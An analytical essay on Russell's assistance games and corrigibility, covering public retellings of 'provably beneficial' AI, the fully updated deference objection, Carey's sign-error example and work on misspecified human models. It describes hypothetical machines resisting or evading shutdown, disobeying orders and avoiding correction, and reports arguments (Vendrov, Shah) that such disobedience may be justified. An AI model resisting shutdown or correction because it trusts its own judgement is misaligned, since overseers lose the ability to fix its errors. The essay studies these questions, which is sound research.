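Russell's strongest phrases, "provably better off" and "guaranteed to be beneficial to us", come from a TED talk and a popular science magazine. When he addressed specialists, he was more likely to describe a theorem as something to aim for. It would have been more cautious to save the stronger phrases for specialists, who already know that a proof depends on its assumptions. He told the public that he had a proof, without claiming to have solved alignment, and left them to judge how much the proof covered.

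### How others retold it

Others used the word "solution" more freely. In October 2019, the month *Human Compatible* came out, Vox published a profile of Russell and wrote in the headline that AI could be a disaster and that a top computer scientist thinks he has the solution. Vox attributed to him a confidence that he had questioned at the end of his book.

Leigh Bureau went further in advertising *Human Compatible*. Its page for the book describes a new foundation that would let people create machines that are "provably deferential and provably beneficial". It adds that solving the problem of control is "not just possible" but the key to "a future of unlimited promise". Advertising copy is poor evidence of what an author believes, but it is often all that people read about a book.

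Journalists who covered the technical work tended to be more careful. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), researchers had "begun to develop" a new method that could "potentially solve" the alignment problem. In AI for Good's *Is 'provably beneficial' AI possible?*, a report on a 2020 keynote by Russell, the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union explained that such AI was not yet possible with current frameworks.

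Retellings could also understate the caveats. Russell told an audience at Northeastern University that he believed "we can make them provably beneficial". Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* describes his examples of robots that delay a stranger's flight to rescue their owner's dinner plans, or abandon their owner's family to help poor people in Sudan, and then concludes that the machines "will still require a lot of fine-tuning". Russell was using these examples to illustrate the problem of how a machine should trade off one person's interests against another's, which moral philosophers have argued about for centuries, but "fine-tuning" makes the problem sound like the last stage of product development.

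The AI safety community also used the word "solution", so it did not come only from careless journalists. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, interviewed Russell about the book when it appeared. Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) introduces the episode by saying that he "proposes a novel solution" and that this leads to a better understanding of what alignment will take. The claim about better understanding is modest, and "solution" may have meant no more than "proposal".

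### The Alignment Forum exchange

In 2019, specialists argued on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, about whether inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) was as close to complete as it seemed. Michael Cohen had posted a two-and-a-half-page proposal for IRL in general environments to show how much the usual descriptions leave out, such as how a machine would turn raw sensor data into a record of what a person did. His main point was that IRL, as typically described, "feels nearly complete", as if adding a better learning algorithm and software that recognises human actions on video would produce a superhuman helper. Cohen thought this feeling was wrong and suggested that researchers spend more effort on fully specified proposals that others could try to break.

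Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, said this sounded like a dig at the center's work. He did not think IRL was nearly complete, and he expected that nobody who had been at CHAI for at least a year thought so either. He had written a series of posts partly to explain that CHAI didn't believe it just needed to run IRL to get "the one true utility function", and wasn't even investigating that plan. He was annoyed at how often he had to argue against this perception.

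Wei Dai, a computer engineer and a regular participant in these discussions, replied that Russell still gave this impression in his many articles and interviews. He quoted the Science Focus article, including the guarantee, and asked whether it didn't sound like the plan Shah had disowned. Shah agreed that it did, but said he did not think it was Russell's actual plan. He added that uncertainty about preferences is central to Russell's account, which makes it a bit different from a search for a single true utility function. Cohen couldn't see the difference. He argued that being uncertain about a utility function means believing that there is a correct one and continuing to update on which it is.

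Shah's concession is significant because he worked at CHAI and was defending it. But Dai had shortened the passage, keeping the sentence in which Russell names many humans and real humans as sources of difficulty and cutting the statements that the results are for an idealised setting and that researchers are mostly in the dark about how people decide. In the full passage, Russell still describes a plan to learn preferences from behaviour, but he sounds much further from completing it.

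Cohen apologised for generalising about how people describe IRL. He still maintained that he had not seen anyone presenting an idea about IRL warn that the difficulty of recognising a person's actions might jeopardise the whole approach.

Dai then asked what he should read to understand Russell's view, and Shah had nothing to recommend. The articles Dai had found were for a general audience. Shah explained that Russell was very busy, and that LessWrong readers were at best a small fraction of the people he was trying to coordinate with, so answering their counterarguments wasn't worth his time. Shah did not know what Russell thought about fully updated deference, the objection that a machine that defers only to learn will stop deferring when it expects to learn nothing more. Dai found this strange. He wanted researchers to write down their disagreements so that funders and policymakers could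 see how many there were.

The exchange shows that the impression was common enough to irritate someone at CHAI, who could see how Russell's popular writing produced it. Shah also said that most of the center's graduate students had somewhat different opinions about what causes the risk and what would reduce it, so the center had no single view to communicate. In a later discussion, another participant reported meeting people who thought of CHAI as simply the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning lab.

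### Readers who thought it was solved

At least one reader concluded that the approach had solved corrigibility. In a later LessWrong thread, a commenter complained that people kept calling corrigibility an unsolved problem. The commenter thought it was solved because an agent uncertain about human values will listen when people correct it. The commenter's only reservation was that training might not reliably produce such an agent.

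Others in the thread disagreed. One replied that a competent learner of human values could become so good at predicting its owner that it no longer needed anything she said, and would refuse to let her shut it down to check its code. The original commenter then accepted that corrigibility in a stronger sense remained unsolved, and recommended testing early versions inside a secure box with other safeguards, so even this reader's confidence was narrower than it first appeared. It is also not clear that Russell was responsible for that confidence, because the commenter said the idea had been popular for years and credited the standard paper on it to MIRI.

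*Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a reader's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is closer to Russell's book. It credits the book with the framework that will bring everyone provably beneficial AI, which is more than Russell claimed. But it also raises one of the main caveats, the question of whose preferences should count, and recommends that AI developers study the long history of that question in moral and political philosophy.

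A few comments like these prove that the misreading was possible. But people who post on such forums are a small and unusual part of Russell's audience, and readers who understood that he was describing unfinished work had less reason to comment. The comments can't show how many people thought the problem was solved, or whether they would have thought so without him.

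## Does the machine stop deferring once it has learned enough?

In the off-switch game, a robot defers because it can learn something from the person's answer, so its reason for deferring weakens as it learns. For the robot whose action is worth either +40 or −60, deferring to a person who never errs is worth 60 × (1 − *p*) more than acting, where *p* is the probability the robot gives to the good outcome. That advantage falls from 18 at *p* = 0.7 to 0.006 at *p* = 0.9999. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the same decline for normally distributed beliefs, where the incentive falls to zero as the robot's uncertainty does.

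Both sides accept this, but they disagree about how much it matters if a machine will eventually learn all it can about what people want and can foresee this. The standard statement of the objection is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about alignment. The article describes the state of research as of 2017 and argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine that starts out uncertain will resist correction in much the same way as a machine with a fixed goal.

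### Why shutdown can win, and what beats it

In Arbital's example, a machine assigns a probability of one third to each of three utility functions, *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃, being the right one. No outcome is close to the best for all three. The machine also models people's behaviour as following the right function, so it predicts that if *U*₂ is right, people left to themselves will do fairly well by *U*₂.

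The machine comes to favour *U*₁ and starts acting on it. Then it sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that *U*₁ is wrong and divides its probability equally between the other two. It now has five options:

- carry on with *U*₁;
- switch to *U*₂;
- switch to *U*₃;
- pursue the average of *U*₂ and *U*₃;
- shut down and let people pursue whatever they want.

Let *c* be the outcome of pursuing the average, and let *h*₂ and *h*₃ be what people would bring about if *U*₂ or *U*₃ were right. The machine prefers shutting down to the compromise when

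½*U*₂(*c*) + ½*U*₃(*c*) < ½*U*₂(*h*₂) + ½*U*₃(*h*₃).

People can be far less capable than the machine and still win this comparison, because all their effort goes towards the right function. Their advantage depends on how badly a compromise between the candidate functions does. If *U*₂ counts paperclips and *U*₃ counts staples, a universe filled half with each probably beats anything people would do, so the machine stays on. With many dissimilar candidates, any compromise is poor and shutdown looks better. Up to this point, Arbital's argument supports Russell's approach.

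The machine can instead avoid being shut down, study people until it has nothing more to learn, and then pursue whichever function the evidence supports. This lets it use people's knowledge along with its own abilities.

The difference can be large. Suppose two functions remain, each equally likely to be right. In this invented example, the machine's best plan for the right function scores 100, and a plan that serves only the wrong one scores 0.

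| Option | Score the machine expects |
|---|---|
| Pick one function and act on it now | 50 |
| Compromise between the two | 50 |
| Shut down and let people act | 60 |
| Stay on, learn which is right, then act | 95 |

The last row is 5 points short of 100 because the machine loses 5 points by learning first. The machine doesn't need to be a very good learner. If it identifies the right function with probability *q*, learning first is worth 100*q* − 5, which beats shutdown whenever *q* is above 65 per cent.

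If one of the two functions is right, people also get 95 instead of 60, so they are better off when the machine ignores the button. If neither is right, people would still get 60 after a shutdown, because they act on what they actually want. Instead, the machine pursues whichever of its two functions better fits their behaviour and produces nothing they value. People lose 60, but the machine expects 95 throughout because it gives the true function a probability of zero.

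People reaching for the button don't know which of these situations they are in. If they give probability *r* to the truth being missing from the machine's candidates, leaving the machine on is worth 95 × (1 − *r*) to them, which is better than shutting it down if *r* is below about 37 per cent. If the wrong function would lead to a catastrophe worth −1,000 rather than 0, the limit drops to about 3 per cent. People therefore most need the switch when the truth is missing from the candidates, which is the case the machine has ruled out.

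### Resisting in advance

A machine can prefer to stay on before it has learned which of its two functions is right, so its uncertainty does not make it safe in the meantime. It already knows that, whichever function turns out to be right, staying on will have been worth 95 and shutting down 60.

Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine will be as corrigible or incorrigible as one that had its final utility function from the start. This is too strong as a description of everything the machine does, since it can't pursue a function it hasn't identified, and until it identifies one it has good reason to be careful and keep its options open. The conclusion is much more convincing about the switch, and it also applies to the machine's learning rule. If the programmers realise that both candidate functions are wrong and try to add a third, the machine expects the change to lead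 it away from the truth, so it has a reason to stop them.

The machine's reason to resist shutdown depends on how much it would lose. A short pause only delays its work, so a machine that expects people to restart it unchanged has little reason to resist. Delay also matters because an assistance game gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose the machine discounts rewards by 5 per cent a year, and people could have their 60 immediately, while the machine's 95 would come only once it had finished learning. It then prefers to stay on only if it expects to finish within about nine years. A slow learner might therefore accept shutdown, but a very capable machine would probably learn quickly.

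Making the machine believe that it can never find out which function is right doesn't solve the problem, as Arbital explains. The machine was willing to shut down because it expected people to act on the right function, and if they do, it can learn the function by watching them. If people would behave the same way whichever function was right, their behaviour isn't suited to the right one in particular. The machine can then probably find a compromise that does better than their behaviour on both functions, so it no longer has a reason to defer to them.

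The remaining possibility is that the machine's uncertainty has nothing to do with human behaviour and no observation can settle it. Russell concedes that in this case the machine just averages its candidate utility functions. If it is permanently split evenly between *U*₂ and *U*₃, it pursues ½*U*₂ + ½*U*₃, which is itself a fixed utility function.

### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten explains this argument with an imagined machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure what the colour is. People try to shut it down and point out that they would at least use the right colour. The machine asks what the colour is, they tell it red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. Alexander then published replies from Russell and Yudkowsky.

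Russell thought the example misrepresented his proposal. His machine begins with a weak prior over utility functions and narrows it gradually. As long as it might learn more, it will choose cautious actions, ask permission and keep observing. It could become certain of a goal as bad as making paperclips only if its designers had assigned zero probability to everything else. He thought this had little to do with the off switch, beyond repeating that a machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to avoid being turned off.

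Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop exploring before it is certain. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts, or when that evidence isn't worth the effort of getting it. If each question lowers its payoff by 0.1, for example, the robot whose action is worth either +40 or −60 stops consulting a perfectly reliable person and acts once it is about 99.83 per cent sure that the action is worth +40.

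Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a collaborator of Russell's and the lead author of the off-switch paper, had made a similar point a year earlier in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that people have to think to work out what they want, and that thinking takes time and effort. In the best solution to an assistance game, the machine may therefore not learn a person's whole utility function, even when it could.

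How soon a machine would stop deferring depends on the stakes. Rohin Shah, the former CHAI student who had defended the center on the Alignment Forum, expects a superintelligent assistant to keep learning for a very long time. If it has billions of years in which to shape the universe, a thousand years of study takes up at most a millionth of that time. The study is worthwhile if it yields even one bit of information with more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of the result. This is a good reply to the worry that a machine would settle for a careless guess. But long study doesn't help if the machine is considering only wrong objectives, such as making red paperclips or making blue ones, because it will still choose one of them.

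Russell also applied the off-switch paper to the option of staying on to learn, treating "do nothing, keep observing" as the action the machine is considering. He sees no problem with this if it is guaranteed to be harmless, but if it might do harm, by using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, the machine can't be sure that people will allow it, so it asks. This deals well with the period of observation. The greater danger comes afterwards, when the machine acts on what it has learned and people may no longer have a switch that works. On Russell's account, it would ask again at that point unless it was already certain what they would decide. Whether that is good enough depends on whether its certainty is justified.

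Alexander and Russell also disagreed about how much a small error matters. Alexander had written that the argument applies even if the machine's final goal differs by only 0.1 per cent from what people want. Russell replied that such a machine would still give people at least 99.9 per cent of the possible utility, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided. This follows if one measures the error by its effect on the outcome, as he did. But a utility function can agree with people about nearly every situation they have encountered and still give its highest score to a situation they would hate. Yudkowsky expects errors of this sort. He said that under any rule anyone currently knows how to state, the machine will finish learning with an average so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

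Neither man showed that he was right. Yudkowsky offered no proof of his claim, which covers every rule anyone can state. Russell described a weak prior that converges on the truth but didn't specify one. Alexander declined to judge between them. He thought the crux was whether the machine could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want, and that everything Russell wrote makes sense if it couldn't, while everything Yudkowsky wrote does if it could.

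Yudkowsky also argued, independently of this crux, that even a perfect learning rule would produce a machine that doesn't accept shutdown. He calls this machine a "Sovereign", meaning one so well aligned that nobody would need to stop it. If its designers left out a line of code, they couldn't add it later.

### Should it obey?

Some replies accept that the machine will stop deferring and question whether this is bad. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Hadfield-Menell about a machine that has learned everything it can from human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell said that if the designers set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty really is gone, "you do actually not need an off switch". He also noted that people's preferences may drift, so the machine might never run out of things to learn. If there is always a 1 per cent chance that a person has changed her mind, the robot with the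 +40 or −60 action has 0.6 to gain by asking her. As the earlier table showed, this gain is too small to make asking worthwhile if she errs 5 per cent of the time.

A footnote in the off-switch paper gives a better reason to keep the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knows a person's utility function exactly may lack some important fact about the world, and could then choose an action that the person knows to be disastrous. A machine with nothing left to learn about values can therefore still have a reason to defer, as long as it thinks people may have noticed something it missed.

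Shah compares an assistant that knows what is good for people to a toddler's parents. A toddler in a fit of anger may wish its parents were dead, but parents who cared only about the toddler's interests would not kill themselves. Likewise, the assistant need not obey every order to shut down. This is a good account of what a good assistant would do, but it is less useful as a guide to building one because it assumes that the parents understand the toddler's interests. People who want to shut down a machine may doubt that it understands theirs. Shah recognises this difficulty. He says that nobody knows how to specify the machine's model correctly, and he agrees that losing the off switch leaves less room for error.

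Ivan Vendrov most directly disputes the objection. He says that almost none of the alignment researchers he knows consider uncertainty about utility functions a promising approach, and that the reason they cite most often is fully updated deference. He thinks they are citing the wrong problem. In Arbital's example, the machine assigns zero probability to what people actually want. Any supporter of the approach would agree that this is fatal, but it is a fault in the prior.

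Vendrov then puts the true function back among the three candidates. The machine refuses to shut down because it believes shutdown would be worse for people by their own standards. If it is right, they should be glad it refused, and if it is wrong, more capable machines should make fewer mistakes. He thinks competition is a more serious danger, because developers may select systems for getting things done rather than for having accurate beliefs. He concludes that the objection is really about a bad prior and the difficulty of keeping beliefs accurate under competitive pressure.

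This analysis is largely correct, and it is consistent with the example with two functions, where people gained from the machine's disobedience when the true function was among the candidates. But a critic can reply that greater capability corrects only what the machine counts as a mistake, which depends partly on its prior and learning rule. A machine that has ruled out the true function will not find it by becoming more capable. Vendrov traces the harm to the prior, but people would want an off switch precisely because the prior might be wrong.

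Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that uncertainty doesn't produce corrigibility once the machine has updated on all the evidence, so designers still need a way of learning values that gives the right answer in the long run. Many researchers think this is extremely difficult, and they became interested in corrigibility because it seemed to let designers get values wrong and fix them later. Christiano takes fully updated deference to show that uncertainty can't give designers that option. Vendrov largely accepted this reading, and said that any remaining disagreement might only be about which argument to show newcomers first.

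Christiano allows that someone might be optimistic because the point where learning runs out seems far away, or because value learning may turn out to be manageable. From a conversation with Russell, he understood Russell to think that the problem may be hard in the limit, but that cognitive science could keep pace with AI so that machines always have a good enough model of people. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a brief stopgap. It is a more modest hope than permanent deference, and it requires researchers to keep improving the model while the machine still defers to them.

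### Can a machine doubt its own learning?

People want to shut down a faulty machine because they believe that its reasoning will reach the wrong answer however much it learns. Arbital suggests that the machine would need to believe this too, but says this is hard to arrange because the machine updates its beliefs when it sees people approach the shutdown button. It then has no reason to think that its new beliefs are bad, since it has just improved them. The machine would have to expect every conclusion it could reach to be wrong, except the conclusion that it should shut down. The article compares this belief to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which a reliable predictor tells you that you will meet Death in whichever of two cities you choose.

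Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about what a shutdown request can achieve. He argues that a request is credible evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, especially if people can express how worried they are. Because a catastrophe would be so bad, even a small increase in its probability can make shutting down the better choice. He says critics who predict that a machine will resist anyway have to assume that it is badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, and need to defend that assumption.

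The earlier arithmetic supports him up to a point. If the machine thinks that staying on has more than about a 3 per cent chance of leading to an outcome worth −1,000, shutdown, worth 60, beats learning first. But the warning has to concern the machine's whole future. If the machine thinks that people object only to what it is doing now, it can stop doing that, stay on and keep learning, as Arbital's machine does when it abandons *U*₁. Thorstad's argument works for a machine that can take a request as evidence that its later judgement will also be wrong. The machine in the objection is confused about human preferences but trusts the process by which it is learning them.

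A participant in another discussion thinks a good Bayesian reasoner would come to doubt this process on its own. Suppose people are terrified of a machine that is sure it is serving them well. If it had given this reaction a one in a billion chance, it should suspect that it has overlooked a hypothesis and look for new ones. A sensible scientist would do this, but Bayes' rule alone doesn't require it, because the rule only compares the hypotheses the machine already has. If the reaction had a one in a billion chance under both of its functions, the odds between them don't change. Designers would have to add a way for the machine to notice when all its hypotheses predict badly and to come up with better ones.

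In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) considers what it would take to make self-doubt permanent. Yudkowsky's original idea of corrigibility was a machine that understands it may be flawed. Gillen says designers must guarantee in advance that the machine keeps this understanding as it learns about the world and corrects its own thinking. A toy prior that never updates certain beliefs is easy to write, but it would be much harder to build a general reasoner that becomes confident about many things, as it must to be useful, without ever becoming confident in its own reliability. He also describes an agent that consults an imagined overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does, so that at some point the overseer becomes irrelevant.

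Other recent proposals add something to uncertainty or make deference a goal in itself. Benavoli and colleagues ask whether designers could choose priors that inherently favour deferring. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that machines should not necessarily learn with precise probabilities. This is relevant to the claim that permanent uncertainty acts like a fixed goal, because to compute the average, a machine needs a definite probability for each function.

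The same paper proposes to solve the shutdown problem with a lexicographic utility, under which the machine compares two plans on the most important goal and looks at the next goal only if they tie. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses a similar ranking, with separate scores for deference and for keeping the switch accessible, and a bounded reward for the task. If deference comes first, the 35 points that the machine expects to gain by staying on can't outweigh an instruction to shut down, however sure it is of them. People then lose those 35 points whenever they press the button by mistake. The designers must also define deference correctly, though that is a much smaller task than defining everything people value.

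### When the objection succeeds

Fully updated deference is a sound objection to relying on uncertainty to protect against a badly designed learner. A machine can keep asking questions for years, become more accurate by its own measure, and still resist correction of an error that it can't represent. It need only expect that, after learning what it can, it will do better than the people who want to stop it, and it can expect this without being certain of anything.

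The objection doesn't show that an uncertain machine will harm people. If its model includes what they want and it learns well, a machine that refuses to shut down may be right. Christiano also thinks that a machine with realistic doubts about human wishes is very unlikely to kill everyone, because people so obviously don't want to die. Yudkowsky's prediction of total loss therefore holds only if the machine's model of people is much worse than the deference argument alone can establish. The likelihood of such a model depends on how a designer turns human behaviour into evidence and on what the designer leaves out.

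## What happens when the machine's model of people is wrong?

The designer of an assistance game has to give the machine three things: a prior over what people might want, a reward model that scores each outcome for each thing they might want, and a model of how people choose, which it uses to infer their preferences from their behaviour. Any of these can be wrong. For example, the owner of a babysitting robot might barricade the door because the park is on fire. If the robot's prior gives zero probability to her wanting the children at home, nothing she does will lead it to infer that she wants this. If its reward model is wrong, it may correctly infer that she cares most about safety and still score the burning park as the safest place to go. If its model of how people choose is wrong, it may mistake the barricade for a game.

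Researchers call all three errors misspecification, and the off-switch theorem covers none of them.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a machine whose reward model may be faulty. The machine chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to a person, and a risky action, worth 2 − 52θ. The value of θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. The person tells the machine what to do, and the machine decides whether to comply. In 90 per cent of cases the machine has the right formula. In the other 10 per cent, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the machine believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ and doesn't account for a possible mistake.

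The faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or 54, depending on θ, and both are better than 1. Its uncertainty about θ is exactly right, but this doesn't help because it estimates that the same action is best either way. The person can't change its choice either. The machine assumes that she recommends the best action at least 99 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random. It therefore treats an order to do anything else as a mistake that is equally likely under both values of θ, and learns nothing about θ from it.

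In 5 per cent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. A loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the game is worth −1.05 to the person, so she would be better off without the machine. Carey then lets the person order a shutdown after the machine has started the risky action but before it does any harm. The faulty machine ignores the order for the same reason as before, and the expected value stays negative.

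The result changes if the programmers hard-code the machine to shut down on command. The person can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it starts the risky one anyway. A working machine earns her 1 and a faulty one earns her 0, so she averages 0.9.

But the command works only if the machine passes through a state in which she can give it. If the faulty machine can avoid that state, it does, and again causes the loss of 50. Carey considers two remedies. One is to give the machine a large reward for shutting down, but then a working machine shuts down too and nobody gains anything. The other, which researchers call utility indifference, gives the machine as much reward for shutting down as it would expect to get by carrying on. In his example, this works if the detour lowers the machine's reward even a little, but fails if the detour raises it a little, which could happen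 if the machine found another use for the button's parts.

Carey chose his numbers so that the person would lose, and they don't show how often programmers make such mistakes. His more general point is that people need a shutdown button when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the machine's prior and reward model being free of errors. He would prefer a small module that checks for shutdown commands, with code simple enough to verify, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it and some incentive to keep it. He thinks an assistance game could probably describe such a machine, but he objects to relying on uncertainty alone.

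In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) later proved that a machine won't harm a person on average if it meets three conditions, which depend on how it behaves rather than what it believes. The machine shuts down whenever she asks. It makes sure she is well enough informed to ask whenever continuing would be worse for her. And shutting it down never leaves her below a neutral level of welfare, which rules out a machine that protects itself by becoming indispensable. Designers would still have to build such a machine, and Carey and Everitt reported that no algorithm yet gave a system the incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

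### Missing considerations

A prior can exclude the truth because the designer forgot something that people care about. Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell (2017) simulated this in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In each round, a person orders a robot to take one of ten actions. Each action has ten features, and its value to her is the sum of those features, weighted by how much she cares about each. Only she knows the weights. She tends to order better actions but makes mistakes. The robot estimates the weights from her orders and then does whatever it thinks best, whether or not she ordered it. The researchers compared its reward with that of a robot that always obeys.

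When its model includes the right features, meaning those she cares about, the robot that thinks for itself does better than the robot that always obeys, because it learns to recognise her mistakes. It also becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are in fact best. When the researchers removed some of these features from its model, it disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than the robot that always obeyed. They write that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret." A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the true model, and still eventually gained the full advantage.

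Suppose someone chooses coffee by taste and price, but her robot's model of her preferences includes only taste. When she orders a cheap coffee and a tastier one is available, the robot concludes that she has made a mistake. If the model instead includes taste, price and the colour of the packet, the robot just needs to observe more orders to learn that she doesn't care about colour.

These results support Russell's case for a broad, weak prior. Milli and colleagues similarly advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. Carey doubts that designers can fully follow this advice. A machine can't feasibly reason about every possible world and every possible set of values, so designers will have to use shortcuts. Those shortcuts must leave the machine able to learn whatever later turns out to matter. A broad prior also wouldn't help his faulty machine, which had the correct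 prior over θ.

Milli and colleagues also looked for a way to detect missing features. Their robot uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights under which the orders it has seen are most probable. Some set of weights will usually make any single order the best choice, so a robot that has seen only one order should nearly always agree with it. If the robot often disagrees with orders considered one at a time, it probably lacks a feature. They therefore had the robot obey for ten rounds while it checked whether it would have agreed with each order taken alone. If it would often have disagreed, it kept obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

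Carey replies with the example of a machine that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the person orders the good one, her order matches the machine's prediction, because it recognises only one action. The test can catch errors that make a person's orders differ from the predictions, but it misses this one because they always match. Once the trial period ends, the machine does the bad action every time, so if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down.

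### Preferences and mistakes

The account of how people choose raises a problem that more features can't solve. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on Arbital, Paul Christiano sees a major advantage in having machines infer a user's preferences and act on them, because researchers can start building and testing such systems now. To see whether the plan could work in principle, he imagines an easy version that gives the machine unlimited computing power and data about human behaviour.

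Christiano argues that even the easy version of the problem, in which the machine has unlimited data, is still hard if the machine has to find a better policy than the one it is learning from. It could imitate a person perfectly, but it would imitate her mistakes too. To do better than she does, it has to know which of her actions were mistakes, and these aren't labeled in the data.

Steinhardt and Evans trace the trouble to a limit of machine learning, which can make a model accurate about things one can observe but helps much less with variables that nobody observes, such as preferences. A model might predict a person's next purchase very well and be wrong about why she makes it. They also raise practical worries, such as having only a short record of each person. A record of one evening might show a student studying without showing whether she enjoys the subject or only wants the degree.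 In an introduction to their essay, Rohin Shah notes that knowing what people would do in every situation would remove this particular worry.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a complete account of a person's behaviour isn't enough to determine her preferences. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure, including any biases, that turns her rewards into behaviour. The machine observes only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour.

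In Russell's example, a chess player blunders. She may want to win but play badly, want to lose and choose her moves well to that end, or have no preference and just move the pieces as she does. With a suitable model of how she chooses moves, each explanation predicts every move she will ever make, so watching more games can't change their relative odds.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here if simplicity means the length of the shortest program in any reasonable programming language. A sensible description of a person contains enough information to work out what she does. A few more lines of code turn this into a second description, in which she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. The second description is therefore about as short as any description can be. Reversing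 both the reward function and the planner is just as easy, and it describes a person who wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always fails to get it.

They also argue that a sensible description is longer than these absurd ones, because it has to include a lot of detail about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include the size of that difference. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible description.

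The theorem applies to a machine that must learn both the preferences and the planner from behaviour. It doesn't mean that preferences are unknowable, since people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that a machine will need some too. Asking questions doesn't remove this need, because an answer is also behaviour, and the machine has to decide whether the person is right about herself. An assistance game leaves room for such assumptions but doesn't specify them.

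Some preferences are so plain that almost any assumptions will reveal them. Christiano's example, mentioned earlier, is that people obviously don't want to die. Suppose a machine starts with odds of a million to one that people do want to die, and that each time someone steps back from a cliff or sees a doctor, this is ten times as likely if people want to live. Six such observations bring the odds to even, and six more make them a million to one that people want to live. Such evidence is abundant, and only a machine that assumed people systematically defeat their own aims would misread it. The argument is strong for preferences that people act on every day, but weaker for those they seldom get to show, such as how they would want a powerful machine to reshape society. Abundant evidence also wouldn't have protected anyone from Carey's machine, whose error lay in what it did with θ.

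### How much error is too much?

No model of people will be perfect, so designers need to know whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in what the machine infers. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan compared several kinds of irrationality in *Human irrationality* (2021). When the robot knew how a person was irrational, her irrationality sometimes made her preferences easier to infer. Wrongly assuming that she was roughly rational with some random error hurt the robot's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a distant one. The robot assumes that she considered both, and concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

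Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that, for any record of behaviour in a task with continuous actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the machine's model predicts but whose real reward function is very different from the one the machine infers. They constructed this person by giving her a bias at exactly the actions in the record, a coincidence they think is unlikely in practice.

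The encouraging result is a limit on the error:

E[‖θ̂ − θ‖²] ≤ (2/*c*) *D*.

θ̂ is the machine's estimate of the true θ. *D* measures how far the model's predictions are from what the person really does, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant *c* is larger when her choices reveal more about θ. If *D* halves, so does the limit. The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once a rising reward has made an option less attractive, a further rise never makes it more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Many natural biases satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

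The researchers tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or who overestimated their control over events, and then with ten real players of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then used an algorithm to infer from the program's behaviour where the pad was. The algorithm's model of the players ranged from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurate the inference, and a small error in the model never led to a very large error in the inference.

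This is the best evidence for the hope Christiano attributes to Russell, that cognitive science can keep pace with AI, but it is limited. The only unknown was the position of a landing pad, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in the right answer, which cognitive scientists don't have. Hong and colleagues also warn that anyone who relies on the limit when the condition fails could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

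In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked the stricter question of which errors a machine can make about people and still be *guaranteed* to learn nearly the right reward function. They score the difference between two reward functions from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. At 0.5, the two are almost unrelated. If the machine is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts future rewards, or about how actions affect the world, it can't guarantee a score below 0.5.

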